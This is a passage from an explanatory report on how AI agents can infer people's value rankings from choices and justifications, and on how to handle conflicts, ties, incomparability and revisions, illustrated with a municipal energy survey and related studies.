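It is more useful to show the participant both rankings and ask about the decision: "Your points put cost-effectiveness first and self-determination last. Your reasons put cooperation and self-determination first. Which ranking should guide the municipality's energy policy, or is neither right?"

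She can answer "Which should guide this decision?" without knowing how her mind works, because she has the authority to decide which ranking she wants the municipality to act on. She could be wrong if the agent asked "Which ranking describes you better?", since that is a question of fact. Her answer about the decision also makes *w* unnecessary. If she says that cooperation should come before cost-effectiveness, the agent can record that order directly.

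The agent would have to explain where the first ranking comes from, because she never ranked any values with her points. She might reply, "I wasn't thinking about cost at all when I gave the municipality 30 points." In that case, the matrix caused the conflict, and the agent should correct the entry for that option instead of changing the balance between her choices and reasons.

The agent could also ask the participant how she divided her points. *Neurophenomenology revisited* describes the elicitation interview, a technique that Pierre Vermersch developed at the end of the 1970s to study how people solve problems. The interviewer asks a person to describe the steps she took and avoids asking why she took them. The participant might say that she started with the residents' option, gave the municipality what seemed fair, and put the remaining 20 points on large sites because she had to put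 them somewhere. The agent would then know to take those 20 points less seriously, which it could not have learned from any overall weight.

### Estimating reliability instead of asking

An agent might try to calculate the balance itself. Researchers in reward learning, who estimate what people want from their behaviour, often assume that people are noisily rational: they usually choose the better option but sometimes make mistakes, mostly when the options are close. In the usual form of this model, the probability of choosing an option *a* is proportional to

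exp(β × U(*a*)),

where U(*a*) is how good the option is for the person and β is how reliably she picks better options. At β = 0 she chooses at random. If one of two options is better by 1 unit, she picks it 73% of the time at β = 1 and 95% of the time at β = 3. An agent with several types of feedback can give each its own β, so that the more reliable types move the estimate further.

In a simplified version of the participant's case, the agent begins with no idea whether cooperation or cost-effectiveness matters more to her. Her points favour cost-effectiveness and her reasons favour cooperation. Suppose that points identify the more important value 70% of the time and reasons do so 80% of the time. The odds in favour of cooperation are then (0.8 / 0.2) × (0.3 / 0.7), or about 1.7 to 1, which is a probability of 63%. If reasons were right only 60% of the time, the probability would drop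 to 39% and the agent would rank cost-effectiveness first.

This calculation weights each source in proportion to the logarithm of its odds of being right, so a source that is right half the time gets a weight of zero. These weights therefore have a definite meaning, unlike the number the participant gave. Choices make up 0.38 of the total weight in the first case and 0.68 in the second.

The percentages are hard to find because there is no answer key. The agent can repeat some questions and see how consistent the answers are, but someone who always writes what she thinks the municipality wants to hear will be very consistent. The choices don't reveal β separately either, because only the product of β and U affects the probabilities. A careful person with mild preferences therefore looks the same as a careless person with strong ones.

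Armstrong and Mindermann add that people's mistakes are often systematic, so a model that treats mistakes as random noise will infer a preference from a repeated mistake. Some researchers avoid part of the problem by making assumptions about the agent. *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for example, proposes a method for agents whose behaviour is guided mainly by their values.

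The calculation also treats points and reasons as independent evidence, but they are not independent when a person writes the reasons to explain the points. If she misunderstood an option, both will contain the same error, and the agent will be too confident in its estimate.

### Choices and explanations in heart transplants

In *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation*, Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026) compared predictions from people's choices with predictions that also used their written explanations. They wanted to learn what people think a system for allocating donor hearts should achieve. Earlier researchers often asked people which of two patients should have priority. Zilberstein and colleagues argue that this confuses means with ends, so they asked about results for the whole system.

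Each question compared two options by their results on six measures: life years gained per donor, survival on the waiting list, the transplant rate within a year, transplant rates for socially and for biologically disadvantaged patients, and the distance that hearts travel. In one question, the second option meant 692 fewer deaths a year on the waiting list but 95 fewer transplants, 55 of them among disadvantaged patients. Participants chose an option or said it was too close to call, and they could add an explanation.

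The researchers assumed that each person gives every measure a fixed weight and prefers the option with the higher weighted sum, so each answer rules out some combinations of weights. For up to 30 questions, their algorithm picked comparisons that split the remaining combinations near the middle. If that was not enough, it then eliminated candidates from a long list until the weights were accurate to within a set tolerance.

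Twenty-six people from academic communities finished the survey, answering between 17 and 74 questions, with an average of 39.8. Those who gave up did so after about eight questions, and the researchers left them out. Life years gained received an average weight of 0.37 and survival on the waiting list 0.28. No other measure averaged more than 0.12.

Each participant then answered ten more randomly chosen questions. The fitted weights correctly predicted 75.8% of these answers, or 80.0% excluding those that were too close to call. For the 13 people who had written explanations, the researchers also asked three language models to predict the answers. The table shows the percentage of correct predictions for this group.

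| What the prediction used | gpt-5.4-mini | Mistral 7B | gpt-6-luna |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier answers and explanations | 64.6 | 70.8 | 73.1 |
| The same, plus the fitted weights | 72.3 | 78.5 | 79.2 |
| Fitted weights for clear cases, language model for close ones | 74.6 | 77.7 | 77.7 |
| Fitted weights alone | 82.3 | 82.3 | 82.3 |

No version that gave the explanations to a language model did better than the fitted weights. This is weak evidence against the idea that written reasons always help. Thirteen people answered ten questions each, so the gap between 82.3% and 79.2% is four of the 130 answers. The researchers also never gave a language model the earlier answers without the explanations, so we can't tell from the table whether the explanations were unhelpful or the models used them poorly. Two of the three models were small.

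The choices were also much more informative than those in the energy survey. Participants saw all six measures in every question, so the researchers did not need a matrix to guess which values an option served. They also had about 40 comparisons per person, whereas the energy survey had a single division of points. An agent with as little choice data as the energy survey probably has more to gain from reasons.

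The published percentages also imply that the fitted weights predicted only about 69% of answers for the 13 people who wrote nothing. Zilberstein and colleagues suggest that the people who explained themselves were more engaged and more consistent. If so, someone's willingness to give reasons may be a sign that her choices are reliable too.

### Why predicting choices is not a neutral test

The study scored every method by how well it predicted more choices of the same kind, which favours choices over justifications. The evaluation of the energy survey probably had the opposite bias, because it relied on people who read the justifications. Suppose a participant writes that fairness to disadvantaged patients matters most to her, but keeps choosing the option with more life years because that measure is at the top of the table. A model that copies her habit will score better than one based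 on her stated priority, even if she would be dismayed to see the combined effect of her choices.

Armstrong and Mindermann make the same point more generally. Opposite goals can produce identical choices, so even an agent that predicts a person's choices perfectly can't determine the person's goals from those predictions.

This matters less if the purpose is to predict choices, as it might be for a shop. Zilberstein and colleagues then used the average weights to design a policy for allocating hearts. In a simulation with data from 2019, the policy achieved 95% of the best possible score under those weights, compared with 66% for the current American policy. Whether the participants would consider that an improvement depends on whether they would endorse the weights, which the ten extra questions did not cover.

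### Trade-offs that people leave out

Another weakness of stated preferences is that people rarely mention the compromises they would accept. *How Should Planning Agents ReSHAPE Their Search Space?* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a traveller who asks for restaurants rated at least 3.8. She might accept a rating of 3.3 if meals cost less than $30, but she doesn't know this until she sees such a restaurant, and an agent that treats her request as a strict requirement will never show her one.

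Zhang and colleagues tested AI agents on 88 travel and 87 shopping requests, each with a simulated user who would accept a trade-off that the request ruled out. The agents could ask the user questions or show her plans, up to ten times in total, before revising the request. On the travel requests, the agents' revisions let in at most 32% of the plans the user would have accepted, weighted by how much she would care. Adding the one missing trade-off was enough to let in more than half. In a separate comparison with the same limit on feedback, showing plans scored higher than asking about preferences, by 9.7 points on a 100-point F1 scale with one model and by 11.2 points with another.

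This is less conclusive than it sounds because the users were simulated. The researchers gave them hidden trade-offs and had them answer without numbers or thresholds, which may put direct questions at a disadvantage. A check with 20 people gave the simulation some support. Their individual choices matched the simulated user's 76% of the time, which is about as often as possible given how much the people disagreed with one another.

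The finding still matters for how an agent should interpret a justification. A participant who says "Our village should decide for itself" may be willing to share control if it lowers everyone's bills, but with a choice weight near 0 the agent would treat her statement almost as a rule. The agent could describe two plans, a solar park that her village runs alone and a cheaper one that it runs with its neighbours, and ask which she would accept and why. Her answer would give the agent a choice and a justification about the same trade-off at the same time.

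## Asking for more reasons when a preference is undefined

Finally, Liscio suggests that an agent could ask for another justification when it can't tell how a person orders two values. In the running example, justifications alone give cooperation ∼ self-determination ≻ cost-effectiveness ∼ nature ∼ leadership, which leaves four of the ten pairs tied. The participant gave one reason for each of the top two values and never mentioned the bottom three. The ranking marks both kinds of tie with ∼, but an agent would have to ask about them differently.

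The two evaluators of the energy survey could answer "I do not know" instead of calling two values equal. Liscio and colleagues discarded these answers, and their rankings have no equivalent.

### Five situations behind a tie

| Situation | What the agent sees | Question to ask | Answer that would settle it |
|---|---|---|---|
| No evidence | She mentions neither value, as with cost-effectiveness and nature. | "What were you thinking of when you gave 20 points to a few large sites?" | A reason that involves one of the values |
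| Real indifference | She mentions both values and favours neither. | "Would a small saving on one of the two plans decide it?" | Yes, whichever plan has the saving |
| Incomparable values | She mentions both values and finds it hard to choose. | The same question about a small saving | No, whichever plan has the saving |
| Evidence both ways | Cooperation explains one choice and self-determination explains another. | "If the other villages outvoted yours, should yours go along?" | She puts one value first or says what it depends on |
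| Misread justification | One of her sentences has no label, or a doubtful one. | "I took 'get everyone round the table' to mean working together. Is that right?" | She confirms or corrects the label |

The agent should check doubtful labels first, because the check is quick and the other questions depend on the result. If the classifier had missed cooperation in her first justification, asking why she had left it out would only confuse her.

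When the agent's evidence points both ways, the participant may still have a clear order in mind. She may also be indifferent, unable to compare the two values, or think that the answer depends on the project. *Modeling Contrary-to-Duty with CP-nets* (2020), which concerns a notation for conditional preferences, makes a similar distinction. Two outcomes may be incomparable because the person has said nothing about some feature, or because the model lacks a link between features she has already described. The missing link is easier to fix. If the participant replies, "It depends on what they want to build," the agent should therefore ask about context instead of asking for more reasons.

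In *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, Flanigan and Si (2026) suggest a way to distinguish some of these cases. In their model, a person is indifferent when nothing she cares about favours either option, such as when a runaway trolley will spare either an old sandwich or a plastic bag. She is in conflict when strong priorities favour opposite options, such as when it will spare either her mother or 1,000 people. Subtracting the evidence for one option from the evidence for the other can give a score near zero in both cases, so Flanigan and Si also add up the evidence on both sides.

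In the running example, a simplified version counts the justifications for each value. Cooperation and self-determination have one each, so the difference is 0 and the total is 2. For cost-effectiveness and nature, the difference and the total are both 0. Flanigan and Si criticise the Delft method for combining values in a single linear score, which hides conflicts like the one between cooperation and self-determination.

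### Total and partial orders

A partial order, unlike a total order, can leave two values unordered. This differs from a tie, which affects how other pairs rank. If cooperation ties with self-determination and ranks above cost, then self-determination must also rank above cost. We can't infer this if cooperation and self-determination are merely unordered. *Preference Reasoning in Matching Procedures* (2017), which applies preference models to a French university admissions platform, accordingly treats indifference (a tie) as information and incomparability (an unordered pair) as a lack of information.

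Liscio and colleagues grant that some values may be incomparable, but they require a total order because partial orders are hard to combine fairly across people. (One passage in their paper describes the preferences as partially ordered, but the formal definition doesn't allow unordered pairs.) This reason is only partly convincing, because total orders have the same problem. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that no method of combining total rankings of three or more options can satisfy a short list of fairness conditions. Requiring a total order also means recording ties that people never expressed.

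An agent could instead keep a partial order during the conversation and complete it only if someone needs a full ranking. *Reasons and Means to Model Preferences as Incomplete* (2018) describes methods that keep every model of a person's preferences that fits her statements, and accept an order between two items only if it holds in all of these models. Suppose the participant has said that cooperation and self-determination each matter more to her than cost. Cost then comes last of the three in every ranking that fits, but cooperation comes first in some and self-determination in others. The agent can report that cost comes last and leave the order of the other two open. More answers can settle their order, but they may not help if she finds the two values incomparable.

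If the municipality later requires a complete ranking, the agent could pick the one closest to the partial order. *Best Complete Approximations of Preference Relations* (2023) develops this idea by looking for the complete order that changes the person's implied choices as little as possible. The agent should label this ranking as an approximation, since she never gave it herself.

### Incomparability and parity

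Standard decision theory assumes that preferences are complete, meaning that a rational person either prefers one of any two options or is indifferent between them. Ruth Chang's *The Possibility of Parity* (2002) sets out a well-known objection, the small-improvement argument. Suppose that a career in law seems neither better nor worse to you than a career in philosophy. Adding $1,000 to the lawyer's salary improves the legal career, but it may still not seem better than the philosophical one. If the two careers had been equally good, the extra money would have made the legal career better. So they were not equally good, although neither was better.

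A sceptic can reply that one career is better, or that the two are equal, and you just don't know which. Chang answers with a choice between coffee and tea. You know how both taste to you, so there is nothing left to find out, yet a slightly more fragrant tea may not taste better to you than the coffee. Chang recognises that this reply is most convincing for matters of taste. A resident's priorities are fairly similar to tastes, because she has some authority over what matters to her. But she may not know how a shared solar park would work in practice, so part of her hesitation may be due to ignorance.

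Many philosophers conclude from such cases that the two options are incomparable. Chang argues that some of them are comparable through a fourth relation, which she calls being "on a par". Suppose that Mozart is neither more nor less creative than Michelangelo, and that they are not equally creative. Suppose also that there is a series of sculptors, each slightly worse than the one before in a single respect, that starts with Michelangelo and ends with a very bad sculptor called Talentlessi. Mozart is clearly more creative than Talentlessi, so they are comparable. If a small change in one respect can never make a comparable pair incomparable, Mozart must be comparable with everyone in the series, including Michelangelo.

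In *Heaps and Chains*, Elson (2014) objects that this argument exploits the vagueness of "comparable". The argument resembles the puzzle in which removing one grain of sand never seems to turn a heap into something else, although removing enough grains must. *Parity and Comparability* also objects to this part of the argument.

An agent doesn't need to decide whether two values are incomparable or on a par. In both cases the person ranks neither first and a small improvement to one doesn't settle the matter, so the agent can record the same thing. The difference concerns what she may reasonably do next, and Chang thinks that she can justify a choice between values on a par but not between truly incomparable ones.

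### The small-improvement test as a question

An agent can't add $1,000 to a value, so it has to ask about plans. Suppose the participant can't choose between a solar park that her village runs alone and one it shares with neighbouring villages. The agent could ask, "If the shared park saved your household €20 a year, would you choose it?"

If she is indifferent between the parks, a €20 saving on either one should be enough to make her choose it. The agent should test the saving on the shared park first and then on the village's own park, because she may choose the shared park with the saving only because she already leaned towards sharing. The agent also has to check that she cares about €20 at all, by asking whether she would rather have the shared park with the saving than without it. If she wants the saving but it doesn't change her mind in either direction, she does not regard the parks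 as equally good.

The agent can offer larger savings to find out how wide the undefined range is. She might choose the shared park if it saved her €200, and the village's own park if that one saved her €300. The agent should also ask, "Is there anything you would need to know to decide?" If she wants to know whether her village could leave the partnership later, she needs information about the plan, and more questions about her values won't help. The descriptions of the parks should be as alike as possible, because any other difference between them could also explain her hesitation.

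A simpler question is whether she would let someone else choose. *On the Elicitation of Weak Preferences* (Gerasimou, 2021) used this idea to test for real indifference. In the experiment, 138 people saw 50 menus of gift cards and could select as many items as they liked from each. One menu was then picked at random for each person. Those who had selected everything on it received a random item, and those who had selected only some items lost money if they switched to one they had left out. This gave people a reason to select several items only if they liked them equally. The choices of 100 people fitted a ranking reasonably well, and 83% of these rankings contained at least one tie, so real indifference seems to be common, at least for gift cards.

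People can leave a moral choice to chance even when they would favor one option if they had to choose. In *Indecision Modeling*, McElfresh, Chan and colleagues (2020) asked people which of two patients should receive a kidney and let some of them answer "flip a coin". When the only difference was that one patient had three alcoholic drinks a week and the other had four, people who had to choose overwhelmingly picked the one who drank less, but most of those who could flip a coin did so.

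In a larger survey, the researchers compared several explanations for each person's coin flips. Among people who ever flipped a coin, the usual assumption, that they do so when the options are nearly equal, fitted best for 27%. For another 21%, the best explanation was that both patients seemed very deserving. A strict model of conflict, in which people hesitate unless one patient is better in every respect, was not the best fit for anyone. A resident who says, "I don't mind, you decide," may be indifferent or may not want to be responsible. Asking her about the small saving as well would help distinguish the two.

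### Pairwise comparisons and cycles

For future work, Liscio and colleagues suggest representing preferences with a matrix that compares every value with every other, instead of a matrix of ones and zeros that links values to options. An entry could be 1 if the row's value matters more than the column's, −1 if it matters less, and 0 if they matter equally. The agent could leave an entry blank when the preference is undefined, which a ranking doesn't allow.

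The matrix can also record circular preferences. For example, the participant might be willing to give up some local control to work with neighbouring villages, and to pay more to keep local control, but not to pay more just to work with the neighbours.

| | Cooperation | Self-determination | Cost-effectiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperation | – | 1 | −1 |
| Self-determination | −1 | – | 1 |
| Cost-effectiveness | 1 | −1 | – |

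She puts cooperation above self-determination, self-determination above cost, and cost above cooperation. No ranking can match all three answers. The ranking cooperation ≻ self-determination ≻ cost reverses one of them, which gives a Kemeny distance of 2, but self-determination ≻ cost ≻ cooperation and cost ≻ cooperation ≻ self-determination are equally close. A method that must produce a ranking would therefore have to pick her top value arbitrarily, or tie all three values at a distance of 3.

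Most cycles probably have more ordinary explanations. If someone has a fixed ranking but gives the wrong answer to 15% of comparisons, independently of one another, any three values form a cycle about 13% of the time (0.85² × 0.15 + 0.15² × 0.85). Five values contain ten groups of three, so the agent should expect about one cycle from mistakes alone. The person may also have had a different project in mind for each answer. The agent can show her the three answers together and ask whether she would change any of them or was thinking of different situations. If she stands by all three for the same project, the agent should keep the comparisons and not force them into a ranking.

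The new matrix couldn't fully replace the old one because it has no entries for options. An agent would still need a rule for turning her 100 points into comparisons between values.

### Asking about one choice

Liscio and colleagues advise agents to ask about specific actions. The participant never explained why she gave 20 points to a few large sites, so an agent could say, "You gave 20 points to generating energy in a few large places. Do you remember why? It's fine if there was no particular reason." If she answers, "Not really, I had some points left over," the agent could reply, "Thanks, then I won't read anything into them," and leave her preferences about cost, nature and leadership undefined.

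This request refers to one choice, suggests no value she might feel obliged to agree with, and makes it easy to say that there was no reason. If the agent had instead insisted, "There must have been a reason. Was it the landscape?", she might have said, "I suppose it keeps the rest of the countryside open." People in the choice-blindness experiments explained choices they had never made, so a reason given under pressure may well have played no part in the original choice.

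The invented reason could badly distort the estimate. Once the agent labels her new answer as nature and landscape, nature keeps its 70 points from the municipality and residents' options under the combined method, because the step that lets justifications override choices takes points only from values that none of her justifications mention. The step that resolves conflicts between justifications can also take points from values she did mention, but it doesn't change nature's score here because the matrix links neither cooperation nor self-determination to large sites. Nature's final score rises from 20 to 90, moving it from fourth place to first, above the two values she had mentioned without being pressed. Under the paper's printed pseudocode, nature would only reach third place. Counting mentions has a less extreme effect, but it doesn't reduce the number of ties, because nature moves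 ahead of cost and leadership and now ties with cooperation and self-determination.

Not asking for more reasons is also risky. The justifications-only method treats the values a participant doesn't mention as equally important to each other and less important than the rest, but she may have left out cost because she took it for granted. She may also care most about something that isn't on the list. If she says, "Everyone should benefit, not just the landowners," she is talking about fairness, which no ranking of the five values can express. The agent should then report that a value is missing from the list and stop asking her to rank the five.

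A language model that interprets her answers may also rank one value above another when she would have said "I can't say". *Who Gets the Kidney* (2025) reports that language models expressed indecision about kidney patients far less often than people did, even when "I need more information" was one of the possible answers. The prompt should therefore ask for the sentence in her answers that supports the ranking, and the agent should leave the pair blank if there is none.

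### When to leave a preference undefined

An agent should stop asking when the participant says she had no reason, or when a small improvement to either plan doesn't help her choose and no missing fact would help either. It should also stop when the order of the two values wouldn't affect any decision. Forcing an answer in these cases hides information about her. Flanigan and Si looked at interviews in which 20 people each talked through three kidney decisions, and found signs of indecision, such as going back and forth, in 18 of them. One person said, "I wouldn't sleep well after making this decision."

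Accepting "undecided" as an answer may help an agent learn faster. Flanigan and Si simulated people who weighed five features and had moderate difficulty choosing. After 100 questions, a learner that used their undecided answers estimated the weights with an error of 0.014, on a scale from 0 to 2. The error was 0.16 when people always had to choose and 0.34 when the learner discarded undecided answers. An undecided answer is informative because it shows that the evidence is weak or nearly balanced.

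Asking the simulated people whether they were indifferent or conflicted made almost no difference to the speed of learning. An agent that only needs to estimate weights could therefore accept "I can't say" and ask why only when the reason affects the next question or the report to the municipality. However, the simulated people reported their indecision accurately apart from some noise. Flanigan and Si warn that real people may overuse "I can't say" to avoid the effort of deciding.

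Leaving preferences undefined also has a cost when someone combines the rankings. In Liscio's dissertation, the combined ranking is the one that minimises

U = (Σ |R(*i*, *v*) − S(*v*)|^*p*)^(1/*p*), summed over all people *i* and values *v*,

where R(*i*, *v*) is the position that person *i* gives to value *v*, S(*v*) is its position in the combined ranking, and a larger *p* gives more weight to large disagreements. The formula needs a position for every value, so an unordered pair has to become an order or a tie first.

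Suppose two residents put nature first, and three others mention only cooperation and self-determination, as the participant did. In the survey study, tied values share the highest position available to them, so nature is third for each of these three. With *p* = 1, the best combined position for a value is the median, which here is third because the three residents who didn't mention nature outnumber the two who did. If the municipality leaves those three out, nature comes first, but that result depends on only two people, who may have mentioned it because they care about it unusually strongly.

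Making people rank options they value equally can also produce a worse decision. In Gerasimou's example, Anna wants her community to plant trees, while Basel and Cora would be equally happy with trees or a playground. If all three have to name one option, Basel and Cora may both name the playground, which wins by two votes to one. Choosing trees would have made Anna better off without making Basel or Cora worse off.

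No simple correction seems reliable. In a pilot study by McElfresh and colleagues, people who had to choose gave 83% of their votes to the more popular patient in each pair. Among people who could flip a coin, the share was 89% if the researchers ignored the coin flips and 77% if they counted each flip as half a vote for each patient. A municipality could instead report undefined answers separately. For nature, it would report that two residents put it first and three gave no evidence, so readers could see how much nature's final position depends on how the municipality treats those three.

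## Revising the estimate without steering the person

After a stakeholder answers a question, the agent has to revise its estimate. It could edit the value-option matrix again, as the survey methods do, keep a probability for each possible ranking and update it, or show the stakeholder her ranking and let her correct it. The choice matters most when she later gives another reason or a different opinion.

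### Editing the matrix again

In the running example, the combined method ranked the participant's values as cooperation ∼ self-determination ≻ cost-effectiveness ≻ nature ≻ leadership. Suppose the agent asks whether anything else mattered when she gave the municipality 30 points, and she answers, "Somebody has to take charge." Her reason expresses the value of leadership. The agent can apply the combined method, as the paper's text describes it, in at least three ways.

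| How the agent uses the new reason | New ranking |
|---|---|
| Starts again from the original matrix with all three reasons | leadership ∼ cooperation ∼ self-determination ≻ cost-effectiveness ≻ nature |
| Continues from the edited matrix with all three reasons | cooperation ∼ self-determination ≻ cost-effectiveness ≻ nature ≻ leadership |
| Continues from the edited matrix with only the new reason | self-determination ≻ cost-effectiveness ≻ nature ≻ leadership ≻ cooperation |

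Only the first result is sensible. In the second, leadership stays last although she has just named it, because the first round erased its link to the municipality option, so her 30 points no longer count towards it. In the third, cooperation loses those 30 points because it ranked above leadership and the new reason doesn't mention it. It falls from joint first to last, although she never took back her wish to get everyone round the table.

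Liscio and colleagues note that repeated use can empty the matrix, since their methods only turn ones into zeros. A single pass cut the average number of ones from 21 to 15.71. They also warn that later rounds of deliberation could accidentally override earlier rounds. They call for different strategies for repeated sessions but don't propose one.

Starting again from the original matrix each time, with everything the person has said, avoids both problems in this example, but it doesn't help when the original matrix lacks a link. In one of the paper's illustrations, someone gives cooperation as a reason for choosing storage, which the matrix doesn't link to cooperation. In response, the method removes the link between storage and cost-effectiveness, but it never adds one between storage and cooperation. An agent in a live conversation should probably add that link, since the person has just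 said that cooperation is relevant.

### Updating probabilities

Alternatively, the agent can treat its estimate as a set of probabilities and revise them with Bayes' rule. For each ranking *r* and answer *a*,

P(*r* | *a*) = P(*a* | *r*) × P(*r*) / P(*a*),

where P(*r*) is the probability of the ranking before the answer and P(*a* | *r*) is how likely somebody with that ranking would be to give the answer. P(*a*) is the overall probability of the answer, and dividing by it makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

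To keep the table short, this example uses only three of the participant's values, which can be ranked in six ways without ties. The agent's starting probabilities are invented for the example and favour the two values she mentioned first. The agent asks whether cooperation or self-determination matters more to her in this decision, and she says self-determination. The example assumes that people's answers match their ranking 85% of the time.

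| Ranking | Before | Probability of her answer | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| self-determination ≻ cooperation ≻ cost | 0.30 | 0.85 | 0.510 |
| self-determination ≻ cost ≻ cooperation | 0.12 | 0.85 | 0.204 |
| cost ≻ self-determination ≻ cooperation | 0.08 | 0.85 | 0.136 |
| cooperation ≻ self-determination ≻ cost | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.090 |
| cooperation ≻ cost ≻ self-determination | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.036 |
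| cost ≻ cooperation ≻ self-determination | 0.08 | 0.15 | 0.024 |

Her answer was 50% likely beforehand, so the first row is 0.30 × 0.85 / 0.50 = 0.51. The probability that self-determination comes first rises from 42% to 71%. The probability that cost ranks above cooperation also rises, from 28% to 36%, although she said nothing about cost. Evidence that cooperation ranks lower makes it more likely that other values rank above it. A resident might find this increase odd, so the agent should be able to explain it.

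If she gives the opposite answer a week later, the same calculation returns every probability to its starting value. This is clearly better than editing the matrix, because no answer permanently erases anything and the order of the answers doesn't matter.

The method depends on the 85%, which somebody has to estimate. It also treats every answer as independent evidence. Hearing "self-determination" twice would raise the probability of that order to 97%, even though the second answer adds little if she was only repeating what she remembered saying. And it treats a change of mind as noise. If her priorities may have changed between sessions, the agent can move its probabilities partway back towards equal before continuing, so that recent answers count for more.

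Allowing ties increases the number of possible rankings to 13 for three values and 541 for five, which is still manageable to calculate. Incomparable values are harder to represent. If the participant finds cooperation and self-determination incomparable, the agent may stay near 50% for each order and wrongly treat this as a lack of information about the participant's ranking. It therefore needs a separate way to record the answer "I can't say".

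### Letting the person correct the ranking

Liscio and colleagues suggest that future work let participants directly adjust their choices or their estimated value preferences, instead of only correcting the labels on their justifications. The participant could then move self-determination above cooperation herself. The agent would not need to assume how often she makes mistakes, and she would have the final say over the ranking that the municipality will use in her name.

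People seem to want other kinds of control too. *Co-Constructing Alignment* (Arzberger, Liscio and colleagues, 2026) reports on four workshops with 12 people who used language models as research assistants. The participants had kept diaries of moments when a model's response didn't fit the situation, and they then designed ways to respond, including maps and sliders for understanding and adjusting the model. Some also wanted the option to deliberately stop using it. The group was small and recruited through academic networks, and the participants imagined tools rather than testing them.

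When a participant corrects the agent's ranking directly, the new position of a value does not show why the old one was wrong. The agent should therefore ask what prompted the change. If she moved cost up because the classifier missed a sentence about money, correcting the label would also give the classifier better training data for other people's answers. Direct correction also favors the agent's order, because she starts from it and has to make an effort to change it. To avoid this, she could arrange the five values herself before the agent shows her its ranking.

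These approaches work well together. The agent can recalculate its probabilities from all of her answers, but her own correction should determine what the municipality receives. If the recalculated estimate still differs from her correction, the agent should keep both and show her the differences.

### Dialogues about a mismatch

Before changing anything, the agent needs to know why an answer conflicts with its estimate. Chen, Tielman and colleagues (2023), in *AI Alignment Dialogues*, studied a similar problem in agents that help people exercise or eat better. They identify three reasons why such an agent's support stops fitting a person: the agent reasoned wrongly, it misunderstood the person from the start, or the person's circumstances, mood, health or desires changed.

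They argue that an agent should talk to the user about such a mismatch instead of relying on behavioural data. Such data cannot show what people would like to do but aren't yet doing, and users find it hard to understand or correct what an agent has learned from it. In a conversation, people can state their goals and values directly. In one example, John complains about his exercise schedule. The agent asks whether he has lost motivation, and he replies that he only wants more variety, such as swimming.

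Chen and colleagues divide the dialogue into phases. Either the user or the agent can start it. They first discuss the immediate problem, such as moving a workout to another day, and the agent may then ask about the values behind the problem to update its model of the user.

Thirteen adults, with an average age of 26, saw six scenarios with sample dialogues in two online focus groups. They did not talk to an agent themselves. Participants reacted badly to the questions about values. In one dialogue, the agent ended by asking whether convenience was also important, so it could record this, and a participant said, "I don't get what the point of that question is for the app." Another felt guilty when the agent in a dialogue seemed to ask, "is health more important than your comfort?" An agent estimating value preferences has to ask very similar questions. Still, one participant preferred a version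 because the agent tried to understand their reasoning.

Chen and colleagues can't say why these questions were unpopular. People may dislike abstract questions, or the conversation may have become personal too quickly. The researchers recommend that agents:

- respond with empathy when someone does something unexpected;
- offer alternatives that still serve the person's goals;
- give factual explanations with their advice;
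- choose their words and framing carefully;
- know when to start and end a dialogue, so that the user stays in control;
- adapt their style to the person.

Some of this advice needs changing for a public consultation. A fitness agent is supposed to push people towards the goals they have set, but a municipality's agent should not push a resident towards cooperation. It should offer alternative interpretations of her answer, not alternative plans. The advice to explain fits better, provided that the agent explains why it is asking: "You gave two reasons that could lead to different plans. I'd like to know which should count more if we can't follow both."

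Chen has continued this work. In *Acquiring Semantic Knowledge for User Model Updates via Human-Agent Alignment Dialogues*, Chen, Tielman and colleagues used focus groups to explore how an agent could keep its information about a user's goals, values and context up to date. In *Why don't you do what you said you would?* (2025), Chen, van Riemsdijk and colleagues studied how an agent can ask about the gap between people's intentions and their behaviour, which resembles the conflict between choices and justifications. Chen's doctoral dissertation at Delft, *Human-Agent Alignment Dialogues* (2026), is about getting such information from people while they are using an agent.

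Other researchers at Delft want agents to help people think about their values as well as state them. In *Conversational Agents for Value Reflection*, Grauwde, Neerincx and Kudina planned an experiment on AI in public safety, such as camera surveillance, with about 20 people in each of three conditions: reading a scenario on paper, talking to an agent with fixed rules, and talking to an agent based on a language model. They expected the language model to produce richer and more diverse reflection because it can bring up new material. That material could also influence what people end up thinking, so an agent that has to report residents' priorities accurately may do better with a more scripted conversation.

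### What to record

The reason for a change determines how the agent should treat the old evidence. If the classifier misread a sentence, the agent should correct the label and recalculate everything that depends on it. If the participant has changed her mind, the old answer was right at the time, so the agent should keep it with its date. If her circumstances have changed, both answers may be right for different situations.

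An agent can handle these cases only if it keeps more than the latest ranking. The record for the new reason in the running example might look like this:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Question, word for word | "Did anything else matter when you gave the municipality 30 points?" |
| What she could see | Her earlier reasons, but no ranking |
| Her answer, word for word | "Somebody has to take charge." |
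| Interpretation | Leadership, which she confirmed |
| Why the estimate changed | She added a reason and withdrew nothing |
| Where it applies | The municipality option in the energy survey |
| Effect | Leadership moves from last to joint first |

The agent should record the exact question it asked, because a resident's answer may depend on the wording. It should also record what the resident could see, because agreeing with a ranking on the screen is weaker evidence than giving the same order unprompted. With this record, the agent can undo one revision without losing the others, and a resident who objects to the result can find out where it came from.

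### When to stop

Liscio and colleagues (2023) write that in value inference, somebody has to decide when the results are good enough to use, for example to design a policy. They compare this to saturation in interview research, the point at which further interviews stop adding anything new. They suggest considering whether stakeholders approve of each step, how much time and effort the process requires of them, and whether the results are still changing.

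The comparison works better for a list of values than for one person's ranking. An interviewer looking for new themes talks to new people, who may well have something different to say. An agent that keeps questioning the same resident may get the same answer because she is bored or wants to be consistent.

A ranking may also be stable because of the method, so stability is informative only if the answers could have changed the estimate. When the agent continued from the edited matrix with all three reasons, the participant's ranking did not change, and an agent that checked only for changes would have concluded that it could stop.

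With probabilities, the agent can check this in advance. After the update above, self-determination is 71% likely to come first. The agent could next ask whether self-determination matters more to the participant than cost. If she says yes, the figure rises to 85%. If she says that cost matters more, it drops to 37%, and cost becomes the most probable top value at 47%. The agent estimates a 29% chance of that second answer. One more answer could therefore still change the agent's estimate of her top value, so the agent shouldn't stop asking yet if the municipality's decision depends on which value comes first.

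The person can also end the conversation earlier, whatever the calculation shows. One participant in Chen and colleagues' focus groups said they would uninstall an app that kept going after being told to stop. An agent that has to finish early should mark the remaining pairs as undefined rather than fill them in.

### From a dialogue to weighted criteria

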